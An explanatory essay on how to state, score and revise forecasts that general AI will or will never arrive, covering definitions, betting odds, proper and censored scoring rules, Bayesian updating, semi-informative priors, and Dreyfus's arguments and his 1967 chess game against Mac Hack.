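# Forecasting general AI as a bet: how a prediction that it will never arrive can be scored and revised

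## What a forecast of general AI must state

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. People disagree about whether and when it will arrive. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in September 2026 that it had arrived. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Others expect that nobody will ever build it, or that it will come too late to matter to anyone alive today.

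Most such statements are hard to check afterwards. Open Philanthropy looked for the track record of old long-range forecasts in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* and learned little, because the forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely included a probability. A forecast that a stranger can check has five parts: an event, a date, a probability, resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide whether the forecast came true) and a judge (the person, panel or rule that applies those conditions). Hassabis's estimate, as reported, has an event and a date. Huang's claim has fewer of these parts. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who spoke of an "AGI era", named a definition, test or threshold.

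### Rewriting "AI will never really think"

The first problem with the sceptic's forecast that "AI will never really think" is the event, since nobody has agreed what observation would show that a machine really thinks. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, met the same difficulty with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it with one about behaviour, namely whether a machine could pass as human in a text conversation. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of the forecasting website Metaculus include a "clairvoyance test", which they credit to Phil Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant who read it could say definitively whether the event had happened. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that has trouble passing, and asking whether an AI will "really think" is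 no clearer.

The first rewrite changes the event being forecast: "No AI system will ever match people across the range of cognitive tasks." The sceptic still cannot win, because an opponent can always answer that the system is coming next year, while a single success at any time would prove the claim false. Adding a date fixes this: "No AI system will match people across the range of cognitive tasks by 31 December 2035." (Scoring an undated "never" while everyone waits requires other methods.) The forecast also needs a probability, such as 95%, because a sceptic who is nearly certain and one who leans slightly towards "no" would both agree with that sentence.

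The resolution criteria take the most work. Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, offer material for them. They divide cognition into ten faculties, among them memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and propose to test AI systems on each with private tasks that an independent third party audits. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. With a judge added, the sceptic's sentence might end up as:

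> There is a 95% probability that, by 31 December 2035, no single AI system will have scored above the median of such a sample in all ten faculties, in results confirmed by an outside auditor. If nobody has run the full set of tests on the leading systems by then, a panel of three people both sides have accepted in advance will decide from the published evidence whether any system would have passed. The same panel settles disputes over wording.

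The forecast's second sentence provides a fallback because much of the test does not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Without the fallback, the sceptic could win the bet in 2036 merely because nobody had written the missing benchmarks.

Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a real-money contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the contract resolved as "no". Gil calls such criteria misaligned, meaning that they are clear enough but about something other than what people wanted to know. Criteria can also have the opposite fault, ambiguity. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by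 the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant", and one candidate was a test kitchen that had at first given its cultured meat away. They needed an arbiter, who was unsure afterwards whether the decision had been correct.

Tight rules leave a judge little room for bias or whim, but a judge with some discretion can still resolve a question sensibly when its wording fails to capture what was meant. Gil notes that forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as events. Metaculus leans towards tight rules and lets only its own administrators resolve questions, so that nobody rules on a question he or she wrote. Some discretion is probably unavoidable for general AI, because the wording has a decade or more to become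 outdated. The choice of judge therefore matters more than it would in a bet on an election.

### Whose definition

The forecast above uses one of many existing definitions of general AI. Under another definition, the same system on the same day could give the opposite result. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, lists "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term.

The best-known commercial definition of AGI is in OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard takes this to mean that the system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do the work without a person directing each action. To test it, a judge would need evidence from workplaces and a ruling on what "most" means and whether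 physical labour counts, which the Charter doesn't provide. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, instead defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, uses the term without defining it. Anyone betting on "AGI as OpenAI defines it" would therefore need to quote the definition they are relying on.

By a different standard, general AI has already arrived. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, argued that current large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text) are generally intelligent. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, and dropped requirements that they thought nobody would impose on a person. As Johnson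 reports for their university, they do not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like architecture or superhuman ability. They consider profitability and speed possible results of general intelligence, not part of it. They sorted the evidence into rising tiers, from adequate conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, to revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make, and held that the leading models had met the first two.

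Chen and colleagues base their case on judging machines by the rule we use for people, whom we credit with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They concede that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They also reject autonomy as a requirement, because they think an oracle that answered only when asked could still be intelligent. This directly conflicts with the Charter, where autonomy is one of the two parts of the definition.

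Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that the claim succeeds only by changing the meaning of the term. A longer version published by Marcus, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. It argues that test scores are weak evidence of such competence because developers train systems on the tests or on close imitations, and that different processes can produce the same output. In one comparison, people and language models judging the reliability of news sources often reached the same verdicts, but the models stayed confident where the evidence was thin, while the people held back. The paper also cites small measured effects on productivity and company returns, from studies dated 2023 to 2025 that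 concern earlier systems than the ones now in use.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, extended the point about processes with the example of a look-up table. A large enough table could in principle give every right answer, but nobody would call it intelligent. He argued that knowing an answer came from an unaided human is evidence about how it was produced, so using that knowledge is not bias. This seems a fair objection to the equal-treatment principle. It is much less useful to a bettor, because a judge in 2035 will have scores and products but probably no agreed way to inspect a system for the right kind of process.

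Critics who count economic definitions of AGI among the later redefinitions are partly right about the history. An early description supports them. It comes from the book for which Legg coined the name, and Burnell and colleagues quote it as mentioning "autonomous self-control" and learning to solve problems unknown to the system at its creation. But in 1997 Gubrud had already described systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence, which is similar to the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Musser concludes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that general AI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others essential faculties are still missing.

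Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one claim against several families of definition to see how much the verdicts would differ. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions that use a full psychometric profile or the efficiency of learning new skills. Under the economic definition it was undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, and presents it as a demonstration that others have yet to validate. Still, one would expect such varied verdicts from the *Nature* exchange.

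A forecast about "human-level" AI must also state which humans it means. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that humans differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that the phrase has no fixed reference point. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and scored GPT-5, a leading model of that year, at 57% of it. Burnell and colleagues use a sample of people and report percentiles, so a forecaster still has to choose a percentile. Matching the median person in every faculty is a far lower standard than matching the 99th percentile in every faculty. A sceptic might reasonably give a 60% chance that AI will not meet the lower standard by 2035 and a 95% chance that it will not meet the higher one. Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still make different forecasts because they use different standards, and their stated criteria will show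 this.

### Odds and the break-even probability

Suppose the sceptic and an optimist accept the wording and bet on it. The sceptic stakes $90 against the optimist's $10, which is odds of 9 to 1. If no system passes by the end of 2035, the sceptic gains $10; if one does, the sceptic loses $90. Write *q* for the probability that none passes. The sceptic's expected gain is

10*q* − 90(1 − *q*) = 100*q* − 90 dollars,

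which is zero when *q* = 0.9. That is the break-even probability, at which a bettor expects neither gain nor loss. In general it equals the bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. For the optimist, who needs a system to pass, it is 10/100, or 10%.

A sceptic who believes the forecast's 95% expects to make $5 on this bet. An optimist who gives a system a 30% chance of passing expects to make $20. Both are right to accept given their own probabilities, and both think it more likely than not that no system will pass.

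### Scoring the forecast

A forecast can also be scored without money or an opponent. Let *p* be the forecaster's probability of the event, here that some system passes by the end of 2035, and let *o* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = ln(*p*) if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. Log scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The sceptic's 95% probability against general AI means *p* = 0.05. The table compares that forecast with the optimist's 30% and a flat "it will not happen".

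| Stated chance that a system passes | Brier, none passes | Brier, one passes | Log, none passes | Log, one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *b* and states *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*), which is smallest when *p* = *b*.

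The Brier and log scores penalise exaggerated confidence differently. A sceptic who believes the chance of general AI is 5% but announces 0% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0025. Under the log score, the same exaggeration carries a 5% risk of an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Anyone who says "never" and means a probability of exactly zero accepts that risk. Under either rule, a single result is weak evidence about the forecaster, because events with a 5% chance do happen.

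### What a bet adds

A sceptic can publish "95%" without risking anything and then forget about it. A bet adds a loss for being wrong and an opponent with a reason to read the criteria closely, ask what "regularly" means before signing, and collect on the closing date. The criteria may still be badly worded, as Dickens and Shlegeris found, but in their case someone did dispute the result.

A bet measures belief less precisely than a stated probability does. If the sceptic takes the 9-to-1 bet purely for the money, he or she must put the chance that no system passes at 90% or more, which could mean 91% or complete certainty. Likewise, we know only that the optimist puts the chance that some system passes at 10% or more. To learn more, we would have to ask each of them for a number, or offer each of them worse and worse odds until they refused.

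## How a forecast of "never" is scored and revised

A closing date of 31 December 2035 makes the sceptic's forecast easy to score but narrows the claim. Someone who thinks general AI will never arrive also thinks it won't arrive in 2036 or 2136, and winning the bet in 2035 doesn't settle whether that is right. To make the whole claim testable in the meantime, the sceptic has to say more than that general AI will never arrive.

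### Why "never" can lose but not win

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no amount of experience can verify a universal statement, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. He also pointed out that a law of nature amounts to a denial that something exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine". The forecast "No AI system will ever match people across the range of cognitive tasks" has the same form, so a single success would refute it, but no number of years without one can prove it.

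The optimist's undated claim, "general AI will come some day", has the opposite weakness. It resembles "unicorns exist", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives as a statement that nobody can definitively show to be false, because failing to find a unicorn in one place does not rule out finding one elsewhere. Popper counted a claim as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. By that criterion, the sceptic's "never" does better than "some day", although it sounds more dogmatic.

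Adding a date helps the optimist as much as the sceptic, because it leaves a finite period to check. Popper's example of a checkable universal claim was one about the height of everyone now living on earth, since somebody with enough patience could measure them all.

Refutation is also less clear-cut in practice than in logic. Popper accepted that one conflicting observation is never enough by itself, since the observation may be mistaken. Scientists have to agree to accept it, and he compared their agreement to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and which a later court can overturn. With general AI, the forecast's judge decides whether to accept a claimed arrival, and one arrival refutes "never" only once the judge has accepted it.

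Popper would have given the sceptic limited credit for the years without general AI. He called a theory that survives hard tests "corroborated", but he denied that a degree of corroboration is a probability. Anyone who wants to reward the sceptic a little for each such year has to depart from Popper's view and ask for probabilities.

### Stating a survival curve

The remedy is to spread 100% over the possible arrival years and "never". Suppose forecaster A gives 80% to "never" and 1% to each of the next 20 years, while forecaster B gives 10% to "never" and 4.5% to each year. Each set of numbers defines a survival curve, which gives, for every future date, the probability that general AI has still not arrived. If *f*(*t*) is the probability of arrival in year *t*, the curve is

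*S*(*t*) = 1 − *f*(1) − *f*(2) − … − *f*(*t*).

After ten years A's curve stands at 90% and B's at 55%. The hazard is the probability of arrival in a given year if it has not arrived before:

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / *S*(*t* − 1).

A's hazard, the chance of arrival in a given year if there has been none before, rises only from 1% in the first year to 1.2% in the twentieth. B's rises from 4.5% to 31%, because B gave a 90% probability of arrival within the 20 years and fewer of those years remain. If ten years pass without an arrival and B then forecasts 4.5% a year for another 20 years, that is a new forecast, and the old one should stay on the record with its score.

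Statisticians who study survival times have long dealt with events that have not happened yet. A patient who is still alive when a medical study ends has a "right-censored" time of death, meaning that the researchers know only that it comes later. A forecast of general AI that somebody scores today is censored in the same way. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, analysed the natural extension of the log score to such cases. For a forecast by calendar year it becomes:

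Censored log score = ln *f*(*t*) if general AI arrives in year *t*; ln *S*(*t*) if it has not arrived by the end of year *t*, when the scoring stops

| Years without arrival | A's score | B's score | A's "never" | B's "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.25 | 84% | 13% |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.60 | 89% | 18% |
| 15 | −0.16 | −1.12 | 94% | 31% |
| 20 | −0.22 | −2.30 | 100% | 100% |

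After ten years without an arrival, A scores ln 0.90 and B scores ln 0.55. The forecasts can also be scored each year, because every year without an arrival adds ln(1 − *h*) to the total, and the ten terms sum to ln *S*(10).

The two right-hand columns come from the same numbers. A put 80% on "never" and 10% on the ten years that have now passed without an arrival. Removing those years leaves 0.80/0.90, or 89%. For B the sum is 0.10/0.55, or 18%. Both forecasters should become more sceptical as time passes, and neither has to change their mind about anything to do so. (The 100% in the last row is a flaw in both forecasts.)

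If general AI arrives in year five instead, A scores ln 0.01, or −4.61, and B scores ln 0.045, or −3.10, which leaves A 1.50 behind. Ten quiet years put A only 0.49 ahead, and A's lead doesn't pass 1.50 until the nineteenth quiet year. Popper's asymmetry still holds under this scoring, but it is milder because the sceptic now gets some credit for being right so far.

The ten-year lead is weak evidence about who has the better forecast. Ten years without general AI were 0.90/0.55, or about 1.6, times as probable under A's forecast as under B's. Someone who initially gave the two forecasts equal odds of being right should now give A's about 62%.

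### When the censored log score is proper

The censored log score rewards honesty in the example, as the ordinary log score does. If A's probabilities are correct, A's expected ten-year score is −0.56 for stating them and −0.85 for stating B's. If B's are correct, B's expected score is −1.72 for stating them and −2.13 for stating A's.

Rindt and colleagues proved that this holds generally under two conditions. The first is independent censoring, which means that when the scoring stops must be independent of when the event happens, given what the forecaster already knew. The second is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the forecast is from the truth, must be finite. In the example, that rules out giving zero probability to a year in which general AI has a real chance of arriving.

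A scorer can satisfy the first condition by choosing the scoring date in advance. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that independence then holds automatically. Their score works because it is an ordinary proper score, applied after everything the forecast puts beyond the scoring date is combined into the single outcome "not yet". After ten years, A's forecast has eleven possible outcomes, with 1% on each of the ten years and 90% on "not yet", and the log score applies to them as usual.

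Public forecasts could easily break the condition. Suppose a sceptic publishes a score every January but stops once AI systems get close to passing the agreed test. The published record then omits the years when the forecast was most at risk, so the sceptic looks better than he or she deserves. An optimist who stops scoring after a run of disappointments distorts the record in the other direction. Jonkers and colleagues warn that when an unobserved factor affects both the event and the stopping time, researchers generally cannot tell from the data alone how large the distortion is.

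Some plausible scoring formulas also reward dishonest forecasts. Rindt and colleagues showed that the survival-CRPS, which compares the whole forecast curve with the outcome, is not proper. With a fixed scoring date, forecasters get their best expected score by claiming that the event is certain to have happened by that date, whatever they believe. In one of their simulations, a false forecast scored 1.65 and the true one 3.88, where lower is better. The censored log score ranked the two correctly. They found that the usual adaptation of the Brier score to censored data can also fail when the stopping time depends on the characteristics of the case. The plain Brier score is still safe for a question such as "by the end of year ten?" once year ten has ended, because the answer is then known.

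Rindt and colleagues' proof is for continuous time. As *Survival Models* (2024) notes, their rule needs the slope of the forecast curve at the exact moment of the event, and few people have such a precise opinion about general AI. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, worked out a version for forecasts in intervals, such as calendar years. A difficulty arises when the scoring date falls inside an interval. If B is scored in the middle of year 11, that year's 4.5% has to be divided between the months already gone and the months still to come, and B doesn't specify how. Yanagisawa's full rule divides it with a weight, the probability that the event will occur in the rest of the interval given that it has not occurred yet. He proved that the rule is proper if the weight is correct, but the correct weight depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows.

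His simpler rule sets the weight to zero. This is a good approximation when the intervals are short, and his experiments suggested using more than 16 intervals. Estimating the weight from the forecast under test would be a mistake. Jonkers and colleagues tried a log score that does this in four simulated settings, and in three of them it ranked the true forecast second. For general AI, the weight is exactly zero if the scorer sets the cutoff at the end of a calendar year.

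After ten years, any scoring formula can test only what A said about those ten years. Imagine a forecaster C who also gives 1% to each of the next 20 years but puts the other 80% on year 21. A and C will have identical scores for two decades, even though C believes that general AI is almost certainly coming and A believes that it almost certainly isn't. Jonkers and colleagues illustrate the general point with a study that follows patients for two years, where any claim about five-year survival has to rest on extrapolation. A claim of "never" always rests on extrapolation, so a scorer can check the early part of a sceptic's curve, but the reasons for believing the rest have to come from evidence other than the score.

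### Probability one

C's forecast also shows a fault in A's and B's. Both assign zero probability to year 21 and every later year, which is why the last row of the table shows 100% for "never". If general AI arrives in year 21, both score minus infinity. They can fix this by splitting the probability they gave to "never" in two. A might give 60% to "never" and 20% to "after year 20", which would leave the scores for the first 20 years unchanged.

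Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, forbids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley advised leaving a little probability, even if only one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Without it, he wrote, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

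His joke illustrates a second problem, separate from the infinite loss. A forecaster who gives "never" a probability of 1 gives the arrival of general AI a probability of 0. Multiplying 0 by any strength of evidence still gives 0, so no result can change the forecast. A sceptic might claim the exemption for logical truths by arguing that general AI is impossible in principle. But that requires certainty that the argument is sound, which is hard to justify for any argument about machines and minds.

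Allowing a small chance that general AI will arrive lowers a sceptic's score very little if it doesn't. A sceptic who gives 99% to "never" and 0.05% to each of the next 20 years scores −0.005 after ten years without general AI, while one who is certain scores a perfect 0. If general AI arrives in year five, the first sceptic scores −7.6, which is very bad, but other forecasts can make up for it over time.

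### Revising after a capability release

A capability release, meaning the publication of an AI model or result that does something earlier systems could not, can change a forecast much faster than the passage of time does. To work out how much the forecast should change, a forecaster needs the probability of the release if general AI is never coming and its probability if general AI is coming.

Suppose A names a particular result and judges that it has a 20% chance of appearing within the year under "never" and a 60% chance under "coming". Ignore the small effect of the year itself. If the result appears, Bayes' rule gives

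(0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.16 / 0.28 = 57%.

The arithmetic is quicker in odds. A starts at 4 to 1 in favour of "never". The result is three times as probable under "coming" as under "never", so the likelihood ratio of 3 cuts A's odds to 4 to 3, or about 57% for "never". B's probability of "never" falls from 10% to 3.6%. A's survival curve must now reflect a 43% chance of "coming". If the release gives no evidence about timing, the probability for each of the 20 years rises from 1% to about 2.1%.

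If the result fails to appear, A's "never" rises to 0.64/0.72, or 89%. Ten years without general AI also raised it to 89%, because both outcomes are twice as probable under "never" as under "coming". Under "coming", A gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving within those ten years. A gave the missing result a probability of 80% under "never" and 40% under "coming". By A's numbers, one failed milestone therefore raises "never" as much as a decade of waiting does, which is the main reason for a sceptic to name milestones.

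A gives the result a 28% chance overall. Weighting the two possible revisions by their chances gives

0.28 × 57% + 0.72 × 89% = 80%,

which is where A began. The same is true of any evidence, because the probability of a claim is always the average of what it would become under each possible finding. Expected revision is therefore zero. A sceptic who is sure that the next few years of AI research will make him or her less sceptical should be less sceptical now, and an optimist who expects to be more impressed every year has the same problem in reverse.

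Upward and downward revisions can average zero and still differ in size and likelihood. A has a 72% chance of a 9-point rise and a 28% chance of a 23-point fall. A sceptic who revises correctly will usually grow slightly more confident each year and occasionally become much less confident all at once, which might look to others like stubbornness followed by panic.

### Writing the likelihoods down first

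This works only if A chose 20% and 60% before the result appeared. Afterwards, a sceptic can say that machines were always going to manage this task and that it was 60% likely under "never" as well. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the forecast stays at 80%. An enthusiast can insist that the result had only a 5% chance under "never", which would take A down to 25%. Both can be sincere, because people who know how something turned out find it hard to recall how probable it seemed before, and nobody else can check their recollection.

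Popper asked for the same discipline because a theory's supporters can always find observations that fit it. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Written likelihoods also produce a forecast that somebody can score within the year, long before anyone knows whether general AI will arrive. A gave the result a probability of 28%, and B's prior with the same likelihoods gives it 56%. If the result appears, A scores −1.27 and B scores −0.58.

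Forecasters also have to record missed milestones, which are easy to overlook because successful releases get press coverage and nobody announces what a system failed to do this year. If A revises after successes but ignores failures, A's average probability for "never" after one round falls to 74% instead of staying at 80%, so A drifts towards "coming" for no good reason. Revising only after failures would raise the average to 86%.

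A loosely worded "never" can't be tested by this procedure. Suppose someone claims that AI will never really think, but nobody has said what would count as thinking. Every release is then as probable under "never" as under "coming", with a likelihood ratio of 1, because a defender of the claim can always reply that this was not real thinking either. Popper made this complaint about psychoanalysis, which he thought could accommodate any human behaviour. He thought Marxism, by contrast, had begun with real predictions, and that its followers added assumptions to save it when those predictions failed. Sceptics about AI can likewise be vague from the start, or state a clear test and withdraw it after a system passes.

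If no release could count against the claim, its defender has no right to cite the lack of releases as support. Withdrawing a test is sometimes justified, because a system may pass in a way that nobody foresaw and that has little to do with the ability in question, which shows that the test was a bad one. The honest course is to record the old forecast as lost and open a new one with a new test and a new date.

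### Counting the failures since 1956

A survival curve also needs a starting point, and for this sceptics often point out that people have tried to build general AI for some 70 years without success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) worked out how much such a record should count, deliberately using very little information about AI itself. His model treats the attempt to build general AI as a sequence of trials, each with the same unknown probability of success (Epoch AI, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, 2022).

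The model needs four choices. The forecaster has to say what counts as a trial, for instance one calendar year of research. The count needs a starting date, and Davidson took 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Then comes the first-trial probability, the chance of success one would have given to the very first trial. The last choice is the number of "virtual successes", imaginary past successes that set how quickly failure should lower the estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is

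1 / (*N* + *n*).

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. Davidson rejected it for this purpose because its results are too high. It implies a 50% chance that researchers would build general AI in the first year of the field, so anyone who held this prior should have been astonished long ago that general AI had not arrived. The table applies the formula to the 70 calendar years from 1956 to 2025 and counts each as a failure. The last column includes a 20% starting probability that general AI will never arrive.

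| First-year chance, if possible | No arrival 1956–2025, if possible | Arrival 2026–2035, if possible and none before | "Never" after 70 failures, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 59% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 81% | 2.6% | 24% |

Seventy years of failure are strong evidence for "never" only if one expected success almost immediately. In the last column, someone who always thought the problem was hard, and gave success 1 chance in 300 in the first year, should have raised their probability of "never" from 20% to just 24%. To hold A's 80% today on that assumption, a forecaster must have held 76% in 1956. The long record of failure then adds very little support for "never", and the sceptic needs some other argument.

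Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%, according to the report's abstract. Part of the spread comes from what counts as a trial. He also measured trials in researcher-years and in the computing power that developers use. Both have grown quickly, so the next decade contains many more trials than an average past decade, which raises the estimate. His basic model gives "never" no probability, because success becomes certain given enough trials. An extension of the model does include some chance that general AI is impossible, and a sceptic would want to treat that version as the main case.

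One reader of Davidson's post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argued for an earlier arrival on different grounds. The number of people interested in the timing of AI has been growing, so a randomly chosen member of that group should expect to live near the end of the period between the idea of AI and its creation. This argument assumes that the period ends with the creation of AI, so someone who doubts that AI will ever be created has no reason to accept it.

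The main objection comes from a commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, at the discussion site LessWrong, who called the prior useless. The commenter denied that a "first trial" is clearly defined, that it has a sensible probability, or that such a probability would bear on later trials. The last point seems right, because research accumulates, whereas Davidson's model treats each trial as another throw of the same dice. In the model, each failure lowers the estimated chance of success the following year, but builders who have worked for nine years on a bridge that has yet to carry traffic may well be about to finish.

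The model still has some use. Anyone who cites 70 years of failure is already relying on some first-trial probability, usually without stating it, and using the model requires them to choose one. In the table, moving that probability from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100 roughly doubles the estimate for the coming decade. A single release with a likelihood ratio of 3 can change the estimate more. A forecaster who has nothing better can reasonably start a survival curve from this prior, and should then revise it based on what AI systems have done since 1956.

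## Claims that general AI is impossible, and what would refute them

Seventy years without general AI is weak evidence that it will never arrive, so a sceptic who puts the probability of "never" at 80% needs a reason why the effort must fail. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus offered one, as have Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues, though they do not all mean the same thing by "never".

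General AI might be impossible in principle, in which case no artificial system could match people. It might be impossible by one method, such as writing rules by hand or learning from data, but possible by another. Or people might be able to build it but never do so, because nobody will pay for it, governments ban it or a catastrophe ends the work.

If general AI is impossible in principle, every method will fail and nobody will build it, but a failure to build it would not show that it is impossible. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that learning from data cannot produce general AI, and thinks that, if it cannot, there is a 50% chance nobody will ever find another way. The argument then supports a 45% probability of "never", not 90%.

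A newly released system can refute a claim about the limits of a method if it uses that method to do something the claim ruled out. A claim that general AI is impossible in principle is harder to test, because every system short of general AI is consistent with it, unless the claim's author also said machines could not perform some lesser task.

### Dreyfus on what digital computers cannot do

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, Dreyfus (1965) compared such predictions with the results in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found early success followed by a stall in all four.

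Dreyfus accepted that stalled progress does not prove a limit, so he argued for one separately. He claimed that digital computers can process only discrete, unambiguous pieces of information, and that everyday life rarely supplies information in that form. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. People stay vaguely aware of such possibilities without checking each one. Dreyfus thought a computer must either check them all and never finish, or exclude some in advance and occasionally miss the one that matters.

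He saw a similar problem in language. The meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context depends on the meanings of the words in it, so a machine that had to fix every meaning exactly would reason in a circle. People avoid this by leaving most meanings vague and making them only as precise as the situation requires.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied angrily and at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that human bettors also miss decisive facts unless they are superhumanly well informed. The racing example therefore shows at most that computers would be fallible, which would not stop them from matching people.

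Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal systems such as checkers. He thought they would make only limited progress in complex formal systems such as chess and Go, and none in the non-formal activities of ordinary life. Real advances in those areas would require "computers of an entirely different sort", the only existing example being the brain. His claim is that one method, the digital computer, cannot produce general AI.

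Dreyfus also contended that no digital computer would master tasks such as solving riddles, translating text that depends on understanding the context, and recognizing varied and distorted patterns. A computer that mastered these tasks would contradict his claim.

### The game against Mac Hack

The chess programs of the time were easy for Dreyfus to criticize. In 1960, one that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote two years before Simon's deadline.

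In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Papert remembered the game as a rout. Simon called it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", according to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves with a single comment, Dreyfus's phrase "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

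He was right about that sentence. It begins with "Still", which SIGART left out, and it describes the programs of 1965. Later retellings depart further from what he wrote. CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of science and technology, says he believed a computer could not beat even a child, which turns his report of one game into a general forecast.

But Dreyfus did make predictions about chess elsewhere in the paper. Programmers were giving their machines a rough version of human judgement about positions, and he called this approach to complex formal systems "doomed to failure". He also expected no significant developments without a new kind of computer, though he never defined "significant".

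Papert used that omission to pose a dilemma. Dreyfus could say that Mac Hack was not significant because it was not world champion and did not think like a person. But then he would be ruling out only superhuman or humanlike play, and would have no grounds for calling ordinary AI researchers deluded. Or he could admit that Mac Hack was significant, but then he had already made one mistake through his habit of inferring permanent limits from current failures.

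The ratings support Papert. Mac Hack scored half a point out of five in its first tournament and received a provisional rating of 1239, a weak amateur's level. Chess for All Ages (2017) found that Mac Hack's provisional rating was 1338 in June 1967 and 1493 later that year. Within about two years of Dreyfus's paper, a digital computer was playing amateur chess and improving quickly.

Simon's forecast failed too, because IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Deep Blue was a digital computer that combined fast search with numerical evaluation of positions, much the approach that Dreyfus had expected to fail. He had granted that a machine could in principle calculate a finite game like chess to the end, but objected that the number of possible moves made this impractical. As Papert complained, Dreyfus never considered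 what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.
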